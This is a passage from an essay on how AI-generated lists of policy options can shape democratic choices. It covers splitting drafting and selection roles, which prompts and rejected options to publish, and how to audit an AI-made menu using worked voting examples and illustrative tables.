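Splitting the work stops any one body from controlling everything, but a single biased body can still keep 50 off the list. If the drafter writes only 60, 70, 80 and 90, even a fair selector cannot offer 50. If the drafter writes every multiple of ten but the selector wants high spending, the selector can forward 70, 80 and 90, and the voters will choose 70. The division works better if each body can restore options that another has removed.

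Separate offices may also depend on the same supplier. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that public bodies often lack the technical staff to judge the AI tools they buy for consultations. They sign contracts with accountability terms they cannot enforce, and they often give up their right to inspect the algorithms. Three formally separate offices that use one company's system may therefore provide less of a check than they appear to.

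Getting lists from several models is easier. Suppose one system lists 60, 70 and 80, and another lists 40, 50 and 60. The combined list contains 50, which beats each of the others head to head. But under plurality voting, 40 wins because the voters at 20 and 35 both choose it and no other option gets more than one vote. A council that combines lists therefore needs a voting rule that handles similar options well, preferably a clone-resistant one. It also needs ideas from people, since different models can omit the same options.

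### What to publish

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs based on a formula that closely matched the answers several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. Marsh describes this as a possible case of chatbots influencing policy but says nobody can prove it. A record of any prompts that officials used would have helped determine whether the formula came from a chatbot.

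For an AI-made menu, a useful record has four parts:

| What the operator publishes | What other people can check |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether somebody asked for only certain kinds of option |
| The model's version and settings | Whether a repeat test uses the same system |
| The sources it read | Which proposals it never saw |
| Every candidate, with reasons for each rejection | Which options software or staff removed |

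The operator should also save the original outputs, because the same prompt can produce a different list next time. Some details may have to stay confidential for a while, such as the lowest price the council would accept for the railway site. An independent auditor could see these details immediately, and the public could see them after the sale.

Existing guidance asks for less. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, set out five principles for policymakers:

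- Control: people decide what the model does and stay able to do the work without it.
- Rigour: they check its output against original sources.
- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision it contributes to.
- Fairness: they look for groups and ideas that it has under-represented, and consult other sources to fill the gaps.
- Transparency: they disclose where and how they used it, with more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only improved the language.

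Under the fairness principle, officials should look beyond the model, which could bring back a missing park option. Keeping the ability to work without the model also helps protect the right to amend. But the transparency principle does not require anyone to publish prompts or rejected options. The paper itself, for example, discloses that an LLM helped collect and synthesise sources, wrote the first draft of a table and assisted with the final editing. This is more than many documents reveal, but readers still cannot tell which model it was or what it left out.

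Many official rules rely on human oversight without explaining what the human should do. The UK's AI Playbook, for example, calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". Marsh objects that such rules assume the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. An official who skims a list and approves it is technically "in the loop". Checking for factual mistakes isn't enough, because every sentence about the sale, the lease and the car park in a slanted list could be true. If fifty officials each receive a similarly slanted list, none of them can see the pattern by reviewing only their own.

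Marsh supports advice that officials try several prompts for any task, and wants them to show how they accepted or challenged the AI's choices. For the railway site, the official could record which prompts they tried, which options appeared under only some of them, and what they added or removed. Councillors could then ask why the park appeared only once. Marsh also asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork. Documentation probably does little unless somebody outside the drafting team has the time and authority to use it.

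### Auditing a menu

An audit can turn these records into an estimate of the setter's power. The basic method is to give two systems the same question and documents, then work out what the same voters would choose from each list. The two lists from the previous example give this result:

| System | Options | Voters choose | Closest contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60, 70, 80 | 60 | Beats 70 by 3–1, with one voter indifferent |
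| B | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | Beats 40 and 60 by 3–2 each |

Switching from B to A raises spending by 10 points without changing what anyone wants, so the setter's effect is 10.

This figure compares the systems only with each other. If B had listed 60, 65 and 90, the voters would have chosen 60 from both lists, and the auditor would have found no effect even though 50 would beat 60. The auditor should therefore include at least one list that people wrote without AI, and let voters add their own options.

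A single pair of lists could also differ by luck or because of one odd prompt. A better audit tries several prompts with each system. Here are some made-up results, showing what the voters would choose from each list:

| | Plain question | Question plus the minister's name | Request for "ambitious" plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 65 |

The minister's name makes no difference here. Switching systems changes the result by 10 regardless of the prompt, while asking for ambitious plans changes it by 15 with either system, so the official who writes the prompt has more influence than whoever buys the software.

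The auditor should repeat each combination, perhaps ten times, which would give 60 lists here. If System A's plain-question result varies between 50 and 70 across runs, a 10-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. When the options are not numbers, the auditor can report how often the winner changes and how many voters would prefer the best option in the whole collection to each list's winner.

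The weak point is the auditor's estimate of what voters want. If the audit puts the median voter six points too high, at 56 instead of 50, voters would appear to choose 60 from both lists, and the effect would disappear. If it puts the median six points too low, at 44, they would appear to choose 40 from System B's list, and the effect would double to 20.

Using an LLM to predict the votes makes such errors likely. In the abortion study, when a participant had given two statements different ratings, GPT-4o predicted the right order 87.4% of the time. If each prediction about the five voters were equally accurate and the errors were independent, the audit would pick the wrong winner in a 3–2 contest about a quarter of the time. A larger electorate would average out only the random errors. Newer models may predict better, but an auditor should test that on the voters in question.

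It is safer to have people rank the options themselves, as councillors could for the railway site. The descriptions should be plain, use the same format, and not reveal which system wrote which option. For a referendum, the auditor would need a random sample of voters. People may change their minds during the debate, so the audit should also report how the result would change if the estimated preferences were somewhat wrong.

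Weinberg recommends that public bodies set up their own audit units and make a meaningful audit a condition of renewing a contract. The auditor should keep the rankings from the operator until the list is final, because whoever sets the options could use the rankings to manipulate the list.
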